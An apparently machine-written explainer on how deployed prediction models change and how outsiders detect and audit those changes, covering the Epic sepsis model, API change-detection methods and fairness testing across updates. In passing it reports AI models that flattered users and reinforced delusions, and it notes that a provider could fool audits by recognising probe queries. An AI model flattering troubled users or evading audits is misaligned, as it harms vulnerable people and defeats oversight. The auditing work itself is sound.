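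Churn can occur without new data. Many training methods start from random numbers and go through the data in random order, so a provider that runs the same program twice on the same records can get two different models. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of several kinds of model 100 times, on simulated patients and on data from a heart-attack trial. Overall accuracy barely changed. The table shows how much the risk estimates for a single simulated patient varied when the true risk was between 40% and 50%. Each figure is the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95% of the estimates.

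| | New sample of 500 records each time | New sample of 5,000 records each time | Same 500 records, new random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network | 49 | 15 | 14 |

Miller and Blume say the random start affects neural networks about as much as new data does. With 500 records, its effect was less than a third as large, but 14 points is still enough to move someone across a cut-off. Commercial lenders train on far more than 5,000 loans, which should make the ranges much narrower. Whether a decision changes also depends on where the cut-off is. In the heart-attack data, the neural networks' estimates varied most for high-risk patients, most of whom were so far above the 7% cut-off that the decision stayed the same.

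A random flip is harder to accept when an applicant's score could have been anything from 43% to 57% depending on a random number. If her score only moves from 49% under one version to 51% under the next, it seems fair for a lender to reply that any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical, and that borderline cases have to go one way or the other. She may notice a flip if she reapplies in unchanged circumstances and gets a different answer, but otherwise flips show up only in records of individual scores.

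### Trust learned on the old version

People who work with a score learn when to ignore it. A loan officer may have noticed that the score is too harsh on the self-employed, so she checks their files by hand. Suppose an update fixes this but makes the score unreliable for people who have recently moved house. She will go on checking the files of the self-employed unnecessarily and trusting the score for people who have recently moved, whose files she should now check by hand.

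*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which each participant made 150 decisions with advice from a classifier (software that sorts items into categories). Participants could learn from experience which kinds of item the classifier got wrong. Halfway through, the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. Participants did better than before if the new version introduced no new kinds of mistake, but worse than before if it did, even though the classifier was more accurate in both cases.

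The researchers measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, compatibility can be as high as 100%. It can also be as low as 81% (65/80), if all of the new version's mistakes (15% of items) are on items the old version got right. The researchers found that retraining on more data can lead to surprisingly low compatibility, and that a provider can raise it by penalising new mistakes during training, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

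Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that performance recovers once users get to know the new version, so the danger is greatest just after an update. Recovery is probably slower in real work than in an experiment with quick feedback, since a loan officer, for example, may wait a year to find out whether a borrower defaults. Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", meaning that users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. In one of his examples, a doctor enters identical details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The doctor cannot assume that the later diagnosis is right just because the version is newer.

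Users can also trust the new version too little. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) warns that experts may reject a model outright if its apparent reasons change from one version to the next. Testing the model alone cannot reveal either problem. An auditor would need records of how often staff overrule the score and how often they are right to do so, and usually only the deployer has them.

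### Learning from its own decisions

Retraining a lender's model tends to correct mistakes in applicants' favour but keep mistakes against them, because the lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose the lender in the running example rejects anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50%, and the score gives 60% to 40 applicants of whom only 8 would default. The lender rejects all 40, so the data for the next version won't show that 32 of them would have repaid, and that version will probably repeat the mistake. If the score had instead given 20% to people of whom 60% would default, the lender would have accepted them and lost money, and the next version would have corrected the error.

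*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that employers learn only about the people they hire, and parole boards only about the prisoners they release. The paper analyzes the same problem mathematically for software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols.

The simplest version has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes that she finds crimes at the area's true rate, that only her finds enter the record, and that the software uses only the counts. The first assumption favours the software, because real patrols may look harder in some places than in others.

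If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols sent to area A settles at a random value that depends on the urn's starting balls and on luck in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to a single area.

If the rates differ at all, the outcome is worse. Let *x* be the share of red balls and λA and λB the two crime rates. On any day the chance of adding a red ball is *x*λA and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *x*)λB, so the expected share of red among the new balls is

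*x*λA / (*x*λA + (1 − *x*)λB)

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. A fair split would send 10/21 of the patrols (47.6%) to A. If half the balls in the urn start out red, 47.6% of the new ones will be red, and the share of red in the urn will fall towards the fair split. But once it reaches 47.6%, only 45.2% of the new balls are red, so it keeps falling. The share of red among new balls is always lower than the share already in the urn, so in the long run every patrol goes to B.

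The problem is that the factors *x* and 1 − *x* weight each area's crimes by how often the officer goes there. Ensign and colleagues propose to cancel these factors by discarding some of the crimes found. When the officer finds a crime, she draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball's colour differs from the first's. The chance of adding a red ball is then *x*λA(1 − *x*) and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *x*)λB*x*. Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new red and black balls arrive in the ratio λA to λB, the ratio of the true crime rates.

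A police force could filter the data without the provider's help, because only the data going into the software change. The researchers tested this on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program, using simulated crimes in Oakland. With unfiltered data, PredPol's split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right value. With filtered data, it hovered around the right value, though with a lot of noise.

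The total runaway depends heavily on the assumption that only crimes the officer finds count. Residents also report crimes, wherever the police are. If reported crimes and those the officer finds have equal weight, the paper's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols in the example above, close to the fair 47.6%. For two areas of Oakland with a bigger difference in estimated drug use, it gives the area with more drug use about 66% instead of the fair 61%. These figures assume that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere, which the researchers doubt. The researchers also say that their correction might fail if the crimes residents report or the officer finds do not track true crime rates.

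Lending data is harder to correct than policing data. Discarding some finds from heavily patrolled areas gives more weight to finds from rarely patrolled ones, but a lender that rejects everyone above a fixed risk score has no outcomes for those people to reweight. It would have to lend to a few of them, chosen at random, or buy data on how they repaid other lenders. The lender cannot detect the problem from accuracy figures, because it can calculate them only for people it accepted. An auditor should look for score ranges or groups with many decisions but no outcomes.

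### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also become less accurate when the data it receives changes, even if its provider doesn't change the model. Researchers call this dataset shift. Hatherley gives several ways it can happen at a hospital: new software stores the same facts in a different format, wealthier people move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis prompts many more people to get checked.

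The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied proprietary system that has faced such changes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it early. Epic, which makes the patient record software that more than half of US hospitals use, released the model in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert.

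In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared Epic's sepsis scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It identified 183 patients with sepsis to whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

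Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the set-up hypothetical because a hospital would first tune the model. It said that a score of 6 suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher cut-off would give ward staff fewer false alarms. It also said that the hospital might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The point about the 183 patients is fair. But a higher cut-off would have missed more than the two thirds of cases missed at 6, and the AUC does not depend on the cut-off.

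A better explanation for the gap is that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work at the same university, which found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

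The 2021 study covers one hospital system over less than a year. It shows that a provider's accuracy figure may not hold under a buyer's conditions, but it does not show that the model deteriorated. The same version has performed both better and worse elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations.

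The COVID-19 pandemic is a clearer case of the data changing while the model stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the increase may have been justified, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. A jump in alerts is still useful as a warning sign because a hospital can see it at once, long before it knows which alerts were right.

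Slower changes are easier to miss. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to a STAT News investigation, used a public dataset of hospital records to train imitations of commercial sepsis models. Over a decade, the AUC of one imitation, a neural network with the same inputs as Epic's model, fell from 0.729 to 0.525, which is barely better than chance. Epic's own model was a logistic regression, so the result is better evidence about the inputs than about Epic's product.

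### Leaving the old version in place

Each of these faults gives a deployer some reason to delay an update, but keeping the old version can also do harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how much worse a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 performed on later patients. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, about 11 of whom would have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for every 100 patients from 2008 to 2010.

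Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It triggered the alerts, while the old model scored the same patients without triggering any. The revised model did better at every site and every cut-off. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model.

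False alarms remained common. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's cut-off could get very different results. The researchers found no sign that the model worked unusually badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But the model gives no reliable score during the first hour to patients without a blood count, and the study left out those who developed sepsis in that time, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. The same kind of patient was also disadvantaged in the simulation by Siddappa and colleagues.

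The study may also overstate the revised model's performance because of a feedback loop. A patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt them to do so. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. In 198,494 visits to the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, the revised model had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Many of the comparisons behind these figures were easy, because two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from there, the AUC of 0.89 dropped to 0.75. Accuracy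 did not decline during the study, but the study lasted less than six months, which is too short to show much about dataset shift.

Switching would probably help most hospitals that still run the old version, although they would first have to train and check the new one on their own patients. In August 2025, almost three years after the revised model came out, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using it and that more than 100 were still using the original.

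## Detecting a change by sending queries

The researchers who compared Epic's two sepsis models knew there were two, but an outsider with black-box access may have to infer from a model's outputs whether it has changed. Methods for this are most developed for language models, the text-generating software behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies rent out these models through an API, an interface that lets customers' programs send requests over the internet and pay for each one. A company serves each model at an address called an endpoint, which anyone with an account can usually query thousands of times for a few dollars.

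### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In mid-2023 many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared its March and June versions on several tasks. One task asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version no longer wrote out any reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. It classified nearly every number as not prime, and since half of the numbers were prime, it got about half right. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

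Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A language model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which the provider does not repeat. The provider then regularly adjusts the model's behaviour with fine-tuning, a cheaper kind of further training. The first version of the study also used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of the model called almost all of those prime too. They concluded that both versions of the model were guessing and only the guess had changed.

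Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still did well. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. A model can do well on the random sample by recognizing numbers with small factors, such as even numbers, while guessing on the rest.

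An auditor can accept the objection and still care about the result. A company that has built software around a model's answers depends on what the model returns to its queries, regardless of what it could return to different ones. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves and warn that such changes can break products.

### Changes under the same name

OpenAI offered the March and June versions at the same time under separate names, so anyone could compare them. A model that changes without changing its name is harder to study, and several such changes became known because users complained.

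In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*). Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a bigger change under the name "gpt-5-chat-latest". They ran 14 simulated conversations with troubled or conspiracy-minded users and compared the results with an earlier test that used the same opening prompts. In August 2025 the model had shown bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, about ten times as much as good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By October the proportions had roughly reversed. The word "latest" allows for OpenAI changing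 the model, but anyone still relying on the August results in October would have been badly wrong about how it behaved.

Providers sometimes change a system without intending to or noticing. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to misconfigured servers on 5 August 2025. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A tester would have struggled to catch it early, since 100 queries in the first weeks would have had only a 55% chance of reaching a misconfigured server even once, if requests were misrouted at random.

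A provider can also change a product without altering the endpoint that outsiders test. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes in the tool and related products. One, made on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. The API was unaffected, so outsiders querying it would not have detected the changes.

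Version labels from the provider do not solve this. OpenAI returned a code called a system fingerprint with each answer and advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system had changed. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. Even the four dated model names, which OpenAI presents as fixed versions, each returned between 37 and 163 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. The codes changed too often for an auditor to start again at each new one and still finish the audit.

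### Telling an update from chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two answers can differ when nothing has changed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) therefore recommends that every study testing for a change include a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much difference chance produces. He also recommends that each study report the smallest change it could have detected. He finds that studies of deployed models seldom do either, though Chen and colleagues came close to a null test by reporting how often answers from the same version differed (2.8% and 7.0%).

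Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal test. The auditor collects two sets of answers to the same prompts, A and B, for example from before and after a suspected update. If the model is the same, an answer from A should resemble an answer from B as closely as it resembles another answer from A. Gao and colleagues measure resemblance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same word or character, and calculate

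distance = (average resemblance within A) + (average resemblance within B) − 2 × (average resemblance between A and B)

Suppose answers within each set match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sets match at 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas an unchanged model would give roughly 0. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations included storing the parameters less precisely to save money and adding a hidden watermark to the text.

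Gao and colleagues then checked 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the parameters of its Llama models, so the auditors could compare each endpoint with the original. Eleven endpoints differed, one of them by about as much as a different company's model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Auditors of a proprietary model have to use their own saved answers in place of the original.

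Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on programming code and found that the test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. Fine-tuning on one subject tends to alter parameters that the model uses for every subject. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has changed may therefore not need to query it about the subject it was fine-tuned on.

### One letter an hour

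Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) took this idea to its limit in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using just the letter "x" as the query. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20 of these probabilities along with the answer. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the answer does. If the probability of the most likely token drops from 67% to 58%, the model will usually give the same answer, but the log-probability shows the drop.

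The auditor sends "x", asks for a single token of output and records the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. She does this *N* times, and later another *N* times. For each token *i* she then takes its average log-probability in the earlier batch, *a*ᵢ, and in the later one, *b*ᵢ. (When a token is missing from one of the returned lists, she uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.) The test statistic is the average gap over all *n* tokens:

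*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₙ − *b*ₙ|) / *n*

Here is an invented example with two tokens:

| First token of the answer | Earlier probability | Earlier log | Later probability | Later log | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It" | 67% | −0.40 | 58% | −0.54 | 0.14 |
| "The" | 20% | −1.61 | 27% | −1.31 | 0.30 |

*S* is (0.14 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.22. Even for an unchanged model, *S* would not be exactly zero, because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests, often on different machines, and this slightly alters the log-probabilities. A permutation test shows whether *S* is too large to be such noise. The auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new batches of *N*, recalculates *S*, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the original one. With ten answers in each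 batch, there are 184,756 possible splits. If the log-probability of "The" was higher in every later answer than in any earlier one, only the original split and the same split with the batches swapped would produce a gap that large for that token.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, deleting some of their parameters or adding noise. The detection score is the AUC, as for the sepsis models. Here it measures how well the test statistic separates altered copies from the unaltered model. The cost is for sending each method's prompts once an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

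| Method | Prompts | Detection score | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on an algebra test | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 passages to continue | 0.670 | $146 |

The new method is clearly cheaper. It is less certain that it detects changes better than the algebra test, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap a lot (0.864 to 0.958 for the new method and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra test). Its advantage is clearest for small changes. It could reliably detect the deletion of 0.1% of a model's parameters, while the algebra test could do so only when about 6% were deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

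At such a low cost, the researchers could watch 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each run of 24 answers with the 24 before it, and counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. This threshold was so strict that they probably missed smaller changes. All but three of the 37 were in models with published parameters, whose users might think they know exactly what they are getting.

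No provider confirmed any of the changes. The researchers had written to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including a dated version of GPT-4o that they monitored from June to December 2025. Over two months the following spring, Ristea and Mavroudis received 129 different system fingerprints when they queried the same model name. The periods do not overlap, but the contrast suggests that most new fingerprints come from changes to the provider's infrastructure that hardly affect the answers.

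### Border inputs

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log-probabilities. A provider can also obstruct the method. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began refusing requests through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to manage with the answers alone. It relies on inputs for which two possible answers are almost exactly tied, which they call border inputs. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it prefers the highest. If the two leading tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

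*p*₁ / *p*₂ = e^((*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *T*)

The table shows how often the leading token appears if no other token comes close. Suppose an update widens the gap between the top two scores by 0.05.

| | Gap before | Gap after | Leading token at *T* = 1 | Leading token at *T* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Border input | 0 | 0.05 | 50% → 51% | 50% → 99% |
| Ordinary input | 2 | 2.05 | 88% → 89% | 100% → 100% |

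At the normal temperature of 1, an auditor would need more than ten thousand answers from each version to detect the difference reliably. At a very low temperature, an ordinary input always gets the same answer before and after the change, so it can't be used to detect it. But a border input goes from getting either of two answers about equally often to getting one of them almost every time, so a few queries are enough. Chauvin and colleagues prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the detectability of a small change falls to zero for ordinary inputs and grows without limit for exact ties.

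Exact ties are easy to find in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. This is probably because computers round the scores and other customers' requests add noise. The auditor sends many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She sends five of these 50 times each for reference, then three times each at every later check. If an input is still perfectly tied, its three answers will all agree a quarter of the time by chance. This would happen for all five inputs in about one check in a thousand, although many real border inputs are less evenly balanced.

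In a trial on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, the researchers found at least one border input on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 candidate inputs and on 76% with 2,000. Letting some models reason before answering raised this to 78%, at extra cost. In tests on altered models, the method reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best alternative that also used only the answers scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 for $67.

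In a separate trial, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had begun answering requests for one Mistral model with an entirely different model. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, because someone other than the researchers recorded the change. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds.

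Border inputs for one model are almost useless for another, so the auditor must find them before the update and look for new ones afterwards.

### What the change did

An alarm from either method doesn't show who is better or worse off. To find that out, the auditor has to compare the two versions' errors group by group. In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this for updates to six commercial systems, three that label images and three that answer questions. Their software grouped similar inputs and searched for groups on which performance had changed. People then checked a few examples from each group to see what they had in common.

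Five of the six updates improved average performance, but across all six the researchers found 63 groups of inputs on which the new version did significantly worse. For example, Google's image labeller became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at recognising people in black-and-white photographs, which would be a serious fault for a newspaper searching its archive. OpenAI's update of GPT-3 improved the answers to 21.2% of questions and worsened the answers to 14%. The providers' release notes were little help; Microsoft's mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

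### False alarms and false comfort

Many of the changes that sensitive tests detect are harmless. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also alter outputs through undocumented settings, such as default instructions and limits on repetition. Its test tries to distinguish these settings from secret substitution, in which a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model. A new setting shifts all the answers a little, while substitution leaves most unchanged and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. This narrows the cause in one case, but an auditor will usually have to ask the provider what changed.

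Tests of behaviour can also miss a large change. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, which was the default setting, its answers to his test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. An auditor who tested only that setting would have passed the model. With reasoning switched off, its answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

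A test that finds no difference is also weaker evidence than it may seem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the questions asked. A provider that knows the questions can adjust a new version to answer them as the old one did, or recognise a lone "x" and return a stored reply. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation would discourage this. An auditor also can't be sure from queries alone that other people receive the same model she tests.

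### Systems without an open endpoint

Providers of credit, hiring and court software rarely offer an endpoint that outsiders can query, so the deployer is usually in the best position to run these tests.

A deployer's test can be much simpler than those for language models. Most scoring models return exactly the same score for the same inputs, so the lender in the running example can resubmit a fixed set of old applications every week. If any score differs, something has changed, and the lender needs no statistics to show it. But the lender cannot rule out a change that affects few people just because every score stays the same. If an update alters the scores of 1% of applicants, a random set of 100 old applications would miss it 37% of the time, and a set of 300 would miss it 5% of the time. The lender can improve the odds of catching such a change by deliberately including rare kinds of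 applicants, such as people with no credit history.

If the tester sees only acceptances and rejections, the idea behind border inputs should help, though Chauvin and colleagues tested it only on language models. An applicant who scores 20% will be accepted before and after almost any update. The decisions for applicants at 49% and 51%, on either side of the 50% cut-off, will flip after quite small updates. Testing these applicants would also reveal whether the lender had moved the cut-off.

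## Measuring whether an update changed how groups are treated

A lender can prove that its score has changed by resubmitting one old application. To show that the change hurt one group more than another, the lender or an auditor may need thousands of cases, and for some measures must wait until the applicants have repaid or defaulted.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender rejects two groups at different rates. She first chooses a significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (usually 5%), and a power, which is the chance of noticing a gap of the size she cares about (usually 80%). If the two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the gap is *d*, she needs this many cases from each group:

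*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

The factor of 7.85 comes from the 5% significance level and the 80% power. For a gap of 5 percentage points between rates near 50%, *n* is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570. Halving the gap quadruples the number of cases needed, because the gap is squared.

An update makes this harder because the auditor has to compare two gaps, each with its own sampling error. If she tests the old version on one sample and the new version on another, she needs about 3,140 cases per group and version, or 12,560 in all, to detect a 5-point change in the gap.

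Only relevant cases count towards these totals. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that an estimate of a true-positive rate uses only the actual positives, so the number of actual positives in the smaller group is what matters. In the invented population used earlier, 24% of group A and 36% of group B would default. For each version, the auditor would need about 13,100 applicants from A and 8,700 from B to find 3,140 defaulters in each group.

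Some groups are too small for any test. If a lender that rejects half its applicants turns down all four members of a small group, this could still be chance, since it would happen one time in 16 without any bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that a group of only a few people may never give conclusive evidence, however large the disparity looks. Roy and colleagues add that a clean audit result has at least three possible explanations: there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small.

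### Running both versions on the same people

An auditor who tests the old version in a boom and the new one in a recession may also mistake a change in the applicants for an effect of the update.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, avoid this by running the old and new versions on the same people. In each reporting period, such as a quarter, the auditor collects new cases with known outcomes and scores them with both the version then in use and the original version, which the provider has kept unchanged. The provider must not have used these cases for training or for deciding whether to update.

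For each version she calculates the gap *g*, which is the rate in one group minus the rate in the other. The measure of change over *T* periods, in percentage points, is

*D* = average over the *T* periods of (|*g*new| − |*g*old|)

A positive *D* means the gap was larger on average than it would have been without the updates. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a gap counts the same whichever group it favours. Ceross and Zhu calculate *D* separately for true-positive and false-positive rates.

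Testing both versions on the same people can also greatly reduce the labelling needed. People whom both versions treat alike cancel out of the comparison, so the sampling error depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on 10% of each group, roughly 630 relevant cases per group are enough to detect a 5-point change. The auditor then has to find outcomes for about 1,260 people instead of 12,560.

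The reduction in variance disappears if the update reverses the gap. When the old version favours group A and the new one favours group B, errors they share add up in *D* instead of cancelling. In one set of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, making the two versions' predictions correlated cut the variance of the estimate by about half when both gaps favoured the same group, but raised it by half when they favoured different groups.

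### Why a 5-point increase looks like 3

Suppose the old version has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the new version has 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The gap has grown from 0 to 5 points, so *D* is +5. Ceross and Zhu calculate that an auditor with 2,000 relevant cases from the first group and 500 from the second in each period would find +3.05 on average.

The absolute values cause this error. The old version's true gap is zero, but its measured gap will typically be a couple of points in one direction or the other. If one audit gives +2 and the next gives −2, the average is correctly zero, but the average of their absolute values is 2. On average, the auditor measures an absolute gap of 1.99 points for the old version. The new version's true gap of 5 points is large enough that chance seldom reverses its sign, so its measured size is only 0.04 points too high on average.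 She therefore subtracts too much and gets an average of 5.04 − 1.99 = 3.05 points.

The error is larger in smaller samples:

| Relevant cases per period (smaller and larger group) | Average excess in old gap | Average excess in new gap | Average estimate of *D* (true value +5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 and 100 | 8.93 | 4.79 | +0.86 |
| 100 and 400 | 4.46 | 1.13 | +1.67 |
| 500 and 2,000 | 1.99 | 0.04 | +3.05 |

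The auditor needs more cases within each period, because adding periods of the same size does not correct the estimate. After ten periods the estimate varies less than a third as much as after one, but it still averages 3.05, so she becomes more confident in a wrong number.

This bias matters most for a model that began with almost no gap, where an auditor will tend to understate the harm done by an update. She will understate the improvement for a model that began with a large gap and lost it. Keeping the signs would remove the bias, but if an update favours one group in spring and the other in autumn, the signed gaps can average to zero. Ceross and Zhu keep the absolute values and recommend reporting each group's rates under both versions alongside *D*.

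Those rates can change the conclusion. In a comparison that used US census records from 29 states to predict employment, the gap in false-positive rates between black and white people was 0.69 points smaller under regular updates than under the original models, but the false-positive rate for black people was 0.56 points higher. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the same predictions by the number of people each record represents, the gap was 0.53 points larger under the updates.

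### More conclusions and more mistakes

An auditor also has to report how uncertain her estimate is, usually with a 95% interval, a range built by a method meant to contain the true value in 95% of audits. Auditors often build this interval with the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws a new sample from the audited cases, with repeats allowed, recalculates *D*, and does this 10,000 times. The "percentile" interval contains the middle 95% of the results. The "basic" interval is the percentile interval reflected around the original estimate. If the estimate is 2.0 and the percentile interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9, the basic interval runs from 1.1 to 3.7.

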